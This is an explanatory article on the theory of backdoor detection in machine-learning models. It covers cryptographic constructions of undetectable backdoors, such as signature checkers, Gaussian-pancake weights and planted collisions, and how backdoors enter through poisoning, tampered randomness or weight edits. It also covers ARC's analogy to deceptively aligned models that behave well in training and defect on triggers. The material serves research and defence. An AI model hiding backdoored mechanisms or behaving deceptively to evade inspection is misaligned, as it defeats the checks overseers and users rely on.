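# Theoretical limits of backdoor detection as a model of hidden mechanisms

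## What is a backdoor, and what is it meant to model?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a change that alters the model's behaviour on rare inputs and leaves it almost the same on ordinary ones. The trigger is the input, or feature of the input, that activates the backdoor. The clean model is the model without the change. Security researchers have built backdoors into image classifiers, malware filters and language models, and have built detectors to catch them. Cryptographers and learning theorists use proofs to study when a defender can find or neutralise a backdoor, and when no defender with realistic computing power can. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, uses these proofs to think about the risk that a model might acquire a harmful hidden mechanism in ordinary training, with no attacker involved.

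*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the security problem with a bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and outputs a decision to approve or refuse. The bank tests it on applications it held back from training and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised. But Snoogle has built in a second mechanism, which lets anyone with a secret key work out how to alter a few bits of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. Snoogle can then sell rejected customers a "profile-cleaning" service.

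The bank's accuracy test was unlikely to catch this. If one application in a million carried a trigger, a random test set of 10,000 applications would have about a one per cent chance of containing one, and a careful attacker can make triggers far rarer.

Formally, the backdoor in this example is a pair of algorithms. The first trains a classifier h̃ and also outputs a key. The second takes any application x and the key, and returns a new application x′ within a fixed small distance of x that gets the opposite answer. If +1 stands for approval and −1 for refusal, this means h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). Each customer's application therefore has its own triggered version.

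Backdoors can take other forms. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a fraud-screening model from a contractor. In one version, the backdoor passes every filing from a secret list of favoured people. In another, it depends on how the filer writes an address, so that "133 E 64th St." passes where "133 East 64th Street" does not. Early attacks on image classifiers used a cruder trigger, a small patch in the picture. All these triggers are rare. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), makes rarity part of its definition of a "trojan", a near-synonym of backdoor, because a trigger that turned up often in normal use would hurt the model's performance and make its users suspicious.

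Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. Honestly trained models have many adversarial examples, which anyone may find and exploit, whereas only people who hold the key can use Snoogle's backdoor. The backdoor also needs a smaller change to the input. In the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, that change has size about d^ε for an input with d coordinates, where ε is a small number the attacker chooses, while naturally occurring adversarial examples need a change of about √d. Snoogle could add its backdoor even to a model whose training method guaranteed that no adversarial examples existed.

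### How a backdoor gets in

Much of the experimental work concerns data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts part of the training data and the victim trains the model. Vassilev and colleagues date the first such attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues published BadNets. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and then assigned any image with the patch to it. Some later attacks left the labels unchanged, though they typically needed more poisoned examples, and others used physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition.

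An attacker can also leave the data alone and tamper with the random numbers used in training, such as those that set a network's initial weights. In one construction from Goldwasser and colleagues, Snoogle runs exactly the algorithm the client prescribed on the data the client supplied, but draws the random numbers from the wrong distribution. This distribution looks like the right one but contains a hidden pattern, for which Snoogle has the key. Snoogle could give the client a valid proof that it followed these instructions and still deliver a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered the source of the random numbers.

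A third channel is to edit a trained model directly, changing its weights or adding components to its architecture until it behaves as the attacker wants. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin made such edits by hand, and their "handcrafted" backdoors got past the defences of the time. Vassilev and colleagues class this kind of attack as model poisoning, and note that it can happen anywhere in a supply chain where one firm's model becomes part of another firm's product.

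*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from ARC (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), lets the attacker replace the original function with any other function of the same class, provided that the two agree on nearly all ordinary inputs. This definition does not depend on how a real attacker would make the replacement.

The choice of channel affects how strong a result is. An attacker who can choose any function in the class can produce whatever a poisoner or a weight editor could produce within it, so a defence that beats this attacker also beats the other two, if the remaining rules stay the same. Impossibility results, however, are strongest when the attacker is weak. The result that Snoogle can win while controlling only the random numbers is more worrying than one that needs an attacker who can write any program.

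### What the defender is trying to do

Suppose the bank suspects that its classifier contains a backdoor. It could try to find out before the first customer applies. This is certification, which ARC calls static detection. The defender has no suspect input to examine and must judge the model as a whole.

Or the bank could start using the classifier and check whether each application activates a backdoor as it arrives. This is runtime detection, which ARC calls dynamic detection. It gives the defender extra information, because any trigger is present in the application being checked. Christiano and colleagues consider this kind of detection sufficient where the attacker gets only one opportunity to modify the model, since it amounts to letting the defender modify the model afterwards. A bank that can recognise a doctored application can refuse to act on the classifier's answer.

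The bank could also try mitigation, which means getting correct outputs from a possibly backdoored model without determining whether it has a backdoor. In a 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, an analogy they credit to the cryptographer Or Zamir. Washing removes germs that nobody can see, and does no harm if there are none. They distinguish global mitigation, which produces an entire clean model, from local mitigation, which produces only the answer a clean model would give on one input. Either kind must take fewer resources than training a model from scratch, because otherwise the bank could train its own model without Snoogle.

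Runtime detection and local mitigation are closely related. Suppose a model has only two possible answers. A defender who could predict exactly what the clean model would output on a given input could flag the input whenever the actual output differed. Conversely, a defender who could reliably detect the trigger would know that the clean model's answer was the opposite of the one given. The mitigation that Goldwasser and colleagues studied in 2024 has a looser requirement. The answers must be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, but they need not match any particular clean model on every input.

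Each task depends on what the defender may inspect. With black-box access, the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, as it would if the classifier ran on Snoogle's servers. With white-box access, it has the full description of the model, including every weight. Both terms refer here to the defender's access, although elsewhere in the security literature they often describe what the attacker knows.

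### What "undetectable" means

Experimenters often call a backdoor undetectable when it evades existing detectors. This leads to a race between better detectors and better backdoors. The cryptographic definition is stricter because it covers every detector that could run in a reasonable time.

"Reasonable" here means efficient, in the sense that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. Cryptographers measure that size by a security parameter n, which for the bank can be the length of Snoogle's key in bits. A test that takes n³ steps is efficient, but trying every possible key is inefficient because it takes 2ⁿ steps. At n = 256 there are about 10⁷⁷ keys, more than any foreseeable computer could try.

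A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not. The definition uses polynomials because an efficient defender has time to repeat a test only polynomially many times. Repeating a test on enough fresh samples can build a slight edge up to near-certainty, but a negligible edge is still negligible after polynomially many repetitions.

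Now let h be a model from an honest training algorithm and h̃ a model from Snoogle's version of it. Let A be any efficient algorithm that examines a model and outputs 1 when it judges the model to be backdoored. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if, for every such A, the difference

|Pr(A(h) = 1) − Pr(A(h̃) = 1)|

is negligible. In other words, whatever test the bank runs, it raises the alarm about as often on honest models as on backdoored ones. A backdoor with this property is computationally undetectable. It is so in the black-box sense if A may only query the model, and in the white-box sense if A may read all of it.

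The definition always compares Snoogle's output with that of a particular honest algorithm. A model that behaves perfectly on every test still fails the definition if it doesn't look like something honest training would produce. For example, an attacker could hide the mechanism by scrambling the whole classifier into unreadable code. That would hide the key well enough, but the bank could easily see that the classifier was not an ordinary neural network.

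The definition also allows the weights to contain evidence of the backdoor that a defender cannot feasibly find. A backdoor is statistically undetectable only if backdoored and clean models have nearly the same probability distribution, in which case even unlimited computation hardly helps. The tampered random numbers do not meet that standard, because a defender with enough of them and unlimited time could find the hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues claim that no efficient defender can find it.

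Claims of this kind are conditional, because nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Multiplying two large primes appears to be one, since no one has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product, but a fast way may exist. Cryptographers instead give a reduction, which shows how to convert any efficient detector for the backdoor into an efficient solution to a problem that people have long failed to solve. If that problem is as hard as it seems, no efficient detector exists.

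So each theorem's guarantee depends on its assumption, and some assumptions are stronger than others. The black-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues requires only that one-way functions exist, which most of modern cryptography also requires. Their white-box backdoor with tampered random numbers requires that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. One such problem is to tell whether the shortest nonzero vector in a given lattice is shorter than some length or longer than a fixed multiple of it. Cryptographers believe that such problems will resist even quantum computers, and are basing new encryption standards on them. This assumption is reasonable, but stronger than the existence of one-way functions alone. All these results also concern sufficiently large n, so on their own they do not establish how well a backdoor with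 a short key would resist detection in a small network.

### The correspondence with deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 to describe a system that reasons about its developers' training objective and performs well on it unless there are clues that training is over. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a short talk on the ARC paper, explains that this is a concern because current training methods offer little assurance about the worst case or about kinds of input that did not occur in training. Methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, are good at improving average behaviour on the kinds of input that did occur.

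The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls an input a defection trigger if it contains such clues and the model stops behaving well on it. A robustly aligned model keeps behaving well on these inputs. The deceptively aligned model and the robustly aligned one therefore act alike on typical training inputs but differently on defection triggers. A backdoored model and its clean counterpart differ in the same way, and ARC matches the two cases term by term. The symbols are those of Christiano and colleagues.

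| Backdoors | Deceptive alignment | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Robustly aligned model | f |
| Backdoored model | Deceptively aligned model | f* |
| Trigger | Defection trigger | x* |
| Distribution of ordinary inputs | Training distribution | D |

The attacker corresponds to the training process. The developer doesn't want a deceptively aligned model, but the analysis treats training as an adversary trying to produce one. Hilton describes this as a worst-case assumption, made because nobody can say in advance what training will produce. ARC lets the attacker choose the clean model f and the distribution D for the same reason. In reality no adversary picks the robustly aligned model, but there may be little that anyone can safely assume about it. ARC considers the correspondence imperfect, especially in the limits it has to place on the attacker.

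The defender's tasks also carry over to deceptive alignment. Certification means determining whether a given model is deceptively aligned. Runtime detection means determining whether the model will defect on its current input, so that a monitoring system can step in. Mitigation means trying to get trustworthy behaviour from the model without determining whether it is deceptively aligned.

Backdoors are useful for studying hidden mechanisms because it is hard to tell from a model's behaviour which mechanism produced it. The bank's classifier may approve one application because the applicant earns enough and another because the last digits of the amount encode a signature. The output is the same, and an investigator who studies ordinary applications will see only the first mechanism. Researchers can also check whether a detection method finds a backdoor, because whoever planted it knows that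 it is there and what triggers it. Such a check is hardly possible with a mechanism that may or may not have arisen in training. In addition, a theorem about efficient defenders applies even to methods that nobody has invented yet. ARC is more broadly interested in what it calls mechanistic anomaly detection, the still informal problem of noticing at runtime that a model has produced its output by an unusual mechanism, whether or not deception is the cause.

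## Can testing a model reveal a backdoor?

The bank could test the classifier on more applications and choose them more cleverly. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions exist, a backdoor can go undetected by every efficient test of this kind. They call the honest training algorithm Train. Snoogle's backdoor consists of two algorithms, which they call Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor returns the classifier h̃ and the key, and Activate uses the key to turn an input into its triggered version.

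Black-box and white-box undetectability both require the backdoored classifier h̃ to be computationally indistinguishable from the honest classifier h that Train produces, for every data distribution. This means h̃ must be about as accurate as h, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test.

The definition doesn't require the key to give its holder an advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the 2022 paper did not analyse whether people without the key could find equally strong adversarial examples. If they could, Snoogle's key would have little value. In his lecture slides *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan adds the missing condition to the definition he co-wrote, which is that changing the model's answer should be hard without the key.

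### A secret pattern

The simplest backdoor in the 2022 paper uses a checksum, which splits the numbers in an input into n groups and records whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. The attacker chooses a secret pattern of n odd-or-even results at random. The backdoored model gives its normal answer unless the input matches the pattern in all n groups, in which case the sign of one chosen number determines the answer.

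Any given input matches each group with probability ½, so it matches the whole pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Someone who knows the pattern can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group.

Suppose that n is 128 and the bank tests random inputs. Srivastava (2026) notes in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that if each test has probability ε of hitting a trigger, the first hit takes 1/ε tests on average. Here that means 2¹²⁸ tests, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At 10¹² tests a second, the expected wait is about 10¹⁹ years, or roughly 800 million times the age of the universe. For a 99 per cent chance of a hit, the bank would have to test for 4.6 times as long.

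Choosing each test based on earlier answers hardly helps, because a miss rules out only one of the 2¹²⁸ patterns. Srivastava proves a bound of the same form for triggers scattered at random among the inputs. However the tester chooses m tests, the probability that any of them hits a trigger is at most mε. After a year at 10¹² tests a second, the bank's chance of finding a trigger would be about one in 10¹⁹. This bound needs no cryptographic assumption and holds even for a tester with unlimited computing power, as long as the number of tests is limited.

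A trigger that is rare in testing may be common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers test on data with little snow and then sell to someone in a snowy region. Suppose a condition occurs in one test in a million but on every trip after the sale, and the car is always safe without it but might be unsafe whenever it occurs. His bound implies that after 100,000 random tests, any method of estimating the car's risk on a scale from 0 to 1 will, in the worst case, be wrong by at least 0.22 on average. A tester can think of snow and add it to the tests, but can't guess a random 128-bit pattern.

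A model with the checksum backdoor has to contain the pattern it checks for, so anyone who reads the model can learn how to trigger the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replaced the checksum with a digital signature.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature lets people check who approved a message. The signer has two matching keys, one secret and one public. The signing algorithm combines the message with the secret key to produce a string of bits, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature is valid for that message. Unlike a signature in ink, a digital signature can't be reused on a different message.

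Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, set a demanding standard of security. The forger may ask the signer to sign any messages he likes, choosing each one after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones. The paper compares the signer to a notary public, who has to sign more or less whatever people bring in. The forger wins if he can then produce a valid signature on one new message, even a meaningless one. In a secure scheme, no efficient forger wins with more than negligible probability.

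The 1988 scheme met this standard on the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. Later work by Naor and Yung, and by Rompel in *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures*, reduced the assumption to the existence of one-way functions. No weaker assumption is enough, since secure signatures require one-way functions. The backdoor needs a slightly stricter standard, in which a new signature on a message that has already been signed also counts as a forgery, but one-way functions are enough for that too.

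### From a signature to a backdoor

To build the backdoor, Snoogle treats every input as a message with a possible signature attached. It divides the input into three parts, x = (w, y, σ). Most of the application is in w. The single bit y stands for the answer that Snoogle wants, and σ is a stretch of n bits with room for a signature. The backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y),

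h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To get an application approved, Snoogle leaves w unchanged, sets y to 0, signs the pair (w, y) with its secret key and writes the signature into σ. The answer is then (−1)⁰ = +1, which means approval. This changes at most n + 1 bits. On an ordinary application, σ contains whatever the customer wrote there, so the signature check fails and the honest classifier h determines the answer.

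Snoogle can do this to any classifier, without seeing the training data, if the inputs are long enough. Signatures in common use are several hundred bits long, and a short loan form may not have that many bits that a customer could change unnoticed. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has much more room, since it consists of 150,528 numbers.

Suppose the bank had an efficient program T that could find an input on which h̃ and h disagree. They can disagree only where σ is a valid signature, so T's output would contain one. A forger with only the public key could therefore use T to forge signatures. He would build h̃ from any honest classifier h, which he can do because h̃ contains the public key but not the secret one. He would then run T on h̃ and copy the signature from the input it found. This would work even if T had to read every weight of h̃, since the forger has the whole model.

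The argument also covers a program A that never finds a trigger and only guesses whether the model has a backdoor. Until A submits an input with a valid signature, every answer it gets from h̃ is the answer that h would have given, so it has nothing on which to base a guess. If Aʰ stands for A running with query access to h, and likewise for h̃, then

|Pr(Aʰ = 1) − Pr(A^h̃ = 1)| ≤ Pr(A submits a valid signature).

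The right-hand side is negligible if the signature scheme is secure, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable if one-way functions exist. The backdoor also doesn't noticeably lower the bank's accuracy figures, because if ordinary applications contained valid signatures more than negligibly often, a forger could get signatures just by collecting applications.

### Customers who compare notes

If the backdoor relied on the checksum, Snoogle's customers could pool their doctored applications and work out how to make more. Anyone who knew the groups could find the secret pattern from a single doctored application. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes the same problem in a different construction, where one secret value activates the backdoor for every input, and adds signatures to solve it.

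Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing examples of its use does not help anyone produce new ones. Their definition compares an outsider who has only the model with one who can also submit as many inputs to Activate as she has time for and see the triggered versions. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs that get different answers from the model. The backdoor is non-replicable if access to Activate increases the probability of success by at most a negligible amount.

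The altered input in her pair must be one that Activate did not give her. Without this rule, she could take a triggered input from Activate, change one bit so that the signature fails, and present the two as a discovery. The comparison with the other outsider is necessary because many honest classifiers have natural adversarial examples, and planting a backdoor cannot prevent people from finding them.

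The signature backdoor passes this test. If the outsider's new input contains a valid signature, she has forged it, which the 1988 standard requires to be infeasible even for someone who has seen other valid signatures. If it doesn't, she has found an ordinary adversarial example. She could have found it without Snoogle's help by generating her own key pair, putting her public key into the model in place of Snoogle's, and signing all the examples herself.

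Non-replicability protects Snoogle's business, since customers have to pay for each application. It also makes testing harder for the bank. An investigator who seizes a thousand doctored applications has good evidence of fraud but can't use them to generate a new triggered input.

### Certificates of robustness

Some training methods aim to guarantee that no small change to an input will alter the classifier's answer. A buyer would want to certify that the model it received has this property. Suppose that Train always produces such models, and that the bank has an efficient certifier that queries a model and accepts those from Train. Snoogle adds its signature backdoor to a model h from Train, producing h̃, and keeps the n + 1 changed bits within the distance that the guarantee covers. Every input to h̃ then has an adversarial example nearby, but the certifier can't distinguish h̃ from h,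 so it accepts h̃ almost as often as h.

An efficient certifier that relies on queries must therefore either reject many honest robust models or accept backdoored ones. Better attack software would not help, because the honest model has no adversarial examples within this distance. The only ones in h̃ come from valid signatures, and no efficient outsider can find any. The bank could attack its own classifier for years without success, and Snoogle could still change the classifier's answer on any application.

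This argument does not cover certifiers that read the weights. One might, for example, use the weights to calculate how fast the model's output can change as the input changes. If the calculation is sound, the certifier will not certify h̃, because changing a few input bits can reverse the model's answer. Only a white-box undetectable backdoor would defeat such a certifier.

### What a reader of the model can see

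In the simplest version of the signature construction, the signature checker is a separate piece of code attached to the network, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. A bank that looked inside the model could find this code and refuse to use the classifier. It could also copy the public key and check every incoming application for a valid signature, which would expose each use of the backdoor. But even knowing exactly what the backdoor does, the bank could not produce a triggered application to demonstrate it.

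A more careful attacker could try to make the checker look like part of the network. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a four-layer network can check signatures for some lattice-based schemes, so adding it to a classifier with at least four layers would not make the classifier deeper. They do not claim that this would fool someone who examined the weights, and they leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) claim to have built language-model backdoors that a defender cannot trigger even with full access to the weights, though they concede that the defender may be able to detect them.

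## Can reading every weight reveal a backdoor?

A bank that reads the weights can find a signature checker because honest training would not have produced one. To survive inspection, a backdoor has to be hidden in weights that would look arbitrary in an honest model too. Some training methods produce such weights by filling the first layer of a network with random values, leaving them fixed, and training only the later layers. In the white-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, Snoogle tampers with these random weights.

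### Random Fourier features

The method they attacked is called random Fourier features, and Rahimi and Recht introduced it in 2007. It turns an input x, which has d coordinates, into m new numbers called features, and then learns a flat boundary that separates approvals from refusals in the space of features. To make the i-th feature, the trainer draws a vector gᵢ of d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, and a single number bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. The classifier is

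h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where the sum runs over all m features and sgn takes the sign of the result. The inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Only the final weights wᵢ depend on the training data.

Snoogle wants a key ω, itself a vector with d coordinates, that reverses the answer whenever someone adds it to an input. Suppose that ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ is 7.5 for one of the features. Adding ω to x then moves that cosine forward by seven and a half periods. The seven whole periods change nothing, and the half period reverses the sign. In general, if ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ = k + ½ for some whole number k, then

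cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + ω⟩ + bᵢ)) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + (2k + 1)π) = −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

The whole number k can differ from feature to feature. As long as every inner product is a whole number plus a half, every cosine changes sign, so the sum does too, and an approval becomes a refusal or the reverse. This works for any final weights, so Snoogle doesn't need to know them in advance, and they can even come from a training method designed to resist adversarial examples.

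In the actual construction, the inner products are only very close to half-integers, so the new sum is very close to the negative of the old one. The answer flips unless the old sum was almost zero. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training keeps the sum a little away from zero, and note that standard methods for finding adversarial examples would handle inputs next to the boundary.

### Weights with a hidden comb

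Snoogle now needs vectors gᵢ that have this property and still look like draws from a normal distribution. It gets them from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, or CLWE, which Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced as a variant of a standard problem in cryptography. A CLWE sample is a pair (y, z) with

y ~ N(0, I_d) and z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1).

Here N(0, I_d) is the distribution of d independent standard normal numbers, s is a secret direction of length 1, γ is a large number, and e is a small random error. "Mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. For example, if γ is 20 and y extends 0.37 units along s, then γ⟨y, s⟩ is 7.4 and z is 0.4 plus the error. The problem is to distinguish such pairs from pairs in which z is a random number between 0 and 1.

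Snoogle makes its weights from only those vectors y for which z is close to ½, and sets its key to ω = γs. Each of these vectors then has an inner product with ω close to a half-integer.

Cryptographers call the resulting distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the secret direction s and follow a normal distribution in every other direction. The hardness proof of Bruna and colleagues requires γ to be at least 2√d. For d = 100 that is 20, so the layers are 1/20 = 0.05 standard deviations apart. Anyone who knew the direction could measure the weights along it and see the layers. Without it, the usual statistics are of little use. Some practical detectors look for a direction in which the data vary unusually, but the pancakes vary almost exactly as much along s as in any other direction.

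A key that changed every coordinate would be easy to notice, so Goldwasser and colleagues also built a sparse version. They put the pancakes in a small random subset of the coordinates and fill the rest with numbers drawn from a normal distribution. With 10,000 input coordinates and 100 of them in the secret subset, the key changes only those 100 and has length 2√100 = 20.

### Why a detector would solve lattice problems

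Suppose the bank had an efficient detector T that read all the weights and could distinguish Snoogle's networks from honest ones. To test whether a batch of vectors were normal or pancakes, someone could use them as the first layer of a network, draw the numbers bᵢ himself, train the final weights on any data he liked, and run T on the result. He would have run exactly the honest algorithm if the vectors were normal, and exactly Snoogle's if they were pancakes. T would therefore distinguish the two kinds of vectors exactly as well as it distinguishes the two kinds of network. The argument also holds if T is shown the training data, because he has that too.

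The rest of the chain comes from Bruna and colleagues, who showed how to turn an efficient algorithm for CLWE into an efficient quantum algorithm that solves approximate versions of well-known lattice problems. The reduction is from the worst case, so the quantum algorithm would work on every lattice, including the hardest. Snoogle draws its key at random and therefore needs typical keys to be safe. A problem can be hard in a few rare cases and easy in most, but a reduction from the worst case rules that out for CLWE.

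*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) later strengthened the case by giving a reduction from the older learning-with-errors problem, and therefore one from worst-case lattice problems that needs no quantum computer. A wider hidden layer wouldn't help the bank either. It contains more random vectors, and extra samples make some infeasible statistical problems easy, but *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) points out that Gaussian pancakes stay hard to detect however many samples there are.

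Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to replicate. Anyone who sees an application before and after Snoogle has doctored it can subtract one from the other to get the key ω. The bank could also prove fraud from one such pair by checking that the inner product of ω with every first-layer vector is close to a half-integer.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. The network averages its features and compares the average with a threshold. Snoogle draws the first-layer weights from a normal distribution with extra variance along a secret direction that has few nonzero coordinates. Detecting such a direction is known as the sparse PCA problem, and Choudhary and colleagues have since used this problem to hide backdoors in image classifiers that were already trained. Adding a multiple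 of the secret direction to an input raises the average above the threshold, so this backdoor can only produce approvals.

The security of the ReLU version depends on the planted clique conjecture. In a random graph on n nodes, someone may have chosen k nodes and connected every pair of them. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can tell whether this has happened when k is much smaller than √n. It concerns random graphs, so it lacks the worst-case guarantee that supports CLWE.

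### How much the key is worth

None of this shows that Snoogle's key lets it do anything others cannot. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this by the strength of a backdoor, which compares what the key's owner can achieve with what the best efficient outsider can achieve after reading the whole model. A strength above 1 means the owner does better. They report that the 2022 Fourier backdoor has a strength below 1 because an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

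The classifier's formula suggests how this can happen. When an outsider adds a nudge of length 1 in a random direction to an input, the inner product of the nudge with each gᵢ is typically about 1 in size, so each cosine moves by roughly a full period and ends up at a nearly random point in its cycle. Averaged over all such nudges, the sum in the formula shrinks to about e^(−2π²), or three billionths, of its original value. Many of the nudges must reverse the sum's sign for the average to be so close to zero. The outsider can therefore expect to flip the answer after a few tries with a change of length 1, while the key in the example above has length 20. The outsider can also confine the nudge to 100 coordinates.

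Goldwasser and colleagues took their figure of about √d for natural adversarial examples from theorems that a random point is very likely to lie within about √d of the boundary of any non-trivial classifier. This is an upper limit, so a particular classifier may have much closer adversarial examples. A similar doubt applies to the ReLU backdoor, because multiplying every coordinate of an input by three triples every feature without a key, although the key changes only a few coordinates.

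The proof of undetectability still holds, but a bank that bought a Fourier-feature classifier from Snoogle would be at greater risk from the classifier's natural fragility than from the backdoor key.

### A pattern that unlimited computation can hardly find

The 2026 construction of Bogdanov and colleagues gives the owner a power that they can prove is exclusive. It applies to networks of any depth, with three constraints:

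- The first layer is a matrix A of independent standard normal numbers, which training never changes. It compresses an input of n numbers to m, with m much smaller than n.
- The remaining layers, taken together, can neither stretch nor shrink distances by too much, a property called bi-Lipschitz.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

Each of these has a precedent. Engineers use random compression to shrink data because it roughly preserves the distances between data points, a result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Researchers have limited how much networks stretch distances in order to make the networks more robust. Digital images already consist of whole numbers from 0 to 255. By comparison, constructions based on obfuscation need even the honest model to contain deliberately scrambled code.

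The second constraint excludes yes-or-no classifiers, including the bank's loan classifier. Such a classifier must reduce its features to one bit, so it maps very different inputs to the same place. The theorem suits networks that output an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. Search engines and face-recognition systems use embeddings to decide whether two pictures match.

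To plant the backdoor, Snoogle chooses a vector z of n entries, each +1 or −1, by tossing coins. It then draws the matrix A so that Az is almost exactly zero. For each row, it picks a tiny number b and draws a normal row whose inner product with z equals b. This amounts to drawing an honest row g and correcting it:

a = g + (b − ⟨g, z⟩) z/n.

With n = 10,000, the inner product ⟨g, z⟩ is typically about 100, so the correction moves each entry by about 0.01, while the entries have a standard deviation of 1. Everything after this step, including the training data and the weight updates, follows the honest procedure.

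The owner can take any input x and form x′ = x + z. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax, the first layer gives almost the same result for both. The later layers cannot stretch this small difference by much, so the outputs are also nearly the same. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair a collision. The later layers cannot shrink distances by much either, so an outsider who found a pair with outputs anywhere near as close would also have found a collision in the first layer. No efficient algorithm can do that if worst-case lattice problems are hard.

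### Honest networks have the same collisions

There are 2ⁿ vectors of +1s and −1s, and an honest matrix A maps them into a space of m dimensions, so some are bound to land extremely close to zero by chance. Let N(A) be the number of these vectors that A sends to within a given tiny distance of zero. For an honest matrix, N(A) is large on average, provided that the distance is not much smaller than 2^(−n/m). Every honest network of this kind therefore very probably contains hard-to-find collisions, and Snoogle's advantage is that it knows where one is.

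This is also why the planted matrix resembles an honest one. Snoogle chooses z first and then a matrix to match, so a matrix with twice as many suitable sign vectors is twice as likely to come up. The distribution of planted matrices is therefore the honest one reweighted by N(A). If N(A) were the same for every matrix, the two distributions would be identical. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that N(A) varies little, and conclude that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. Total variation distance is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it limits every test the bank could run, however much computing power it has.

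An investigator with unlimited time could search all 2ⁿ sign vectors and find z. But she would also find similar vectors, both in this model and in honest ones, so finding z would not be evidence of tampering. An investigator who found the layers in the Fourier weights, however, would have caught Snoogle.

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a developer such as Snoogle could also use the vector z honestly, by planting it in its own model and revealing it later to prove who trained the model. Anyone could check the claim by running the model on z and on an input of all zeros and comparing the outputs. Revealing z gives the key away, but the developer could make the claim repeatedly by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone knows a secret without disclosing it.

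### The numbers for one network

For a network with n = 10,000 inputs and a first layer that compresses them to m = 100, the total variation distance is √(100/10,000) = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the bank thought its model was equally likely to be honest or backdoored, no test could be right more than 55 per cent of the time.

The owner's guaranteed advantage is of order 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by the distortion of the later layers, which is the ratio between the most and the least they can stretch a distance. Here 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and √(nm) is 1,000, so the advantage is about 10²⁷ before accounting for distortion. Distortion can be large in a deep network. The theorem assumes leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with 0. At the usual slope of 0.01, each layer of them can multiply the distortion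 by 100, so ten layers could reduce the guaranteed advantage to about 10⁷, which is still very large.

A detection advantage of 0.1 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe an easy test that achieves an advantage of this order. The bank adds up the squares of all the entries of A. An honest matrix has a million entries, so the total is 1,000,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. Planting z removes nearly all the variation along one direction in each of the 100 rows, which lowers the average total by about 100. If the bank flags every model whose total is at most 999,950, it will flag about 51.4 per cent of backdoored models and 48.6 per cent of honest ones.

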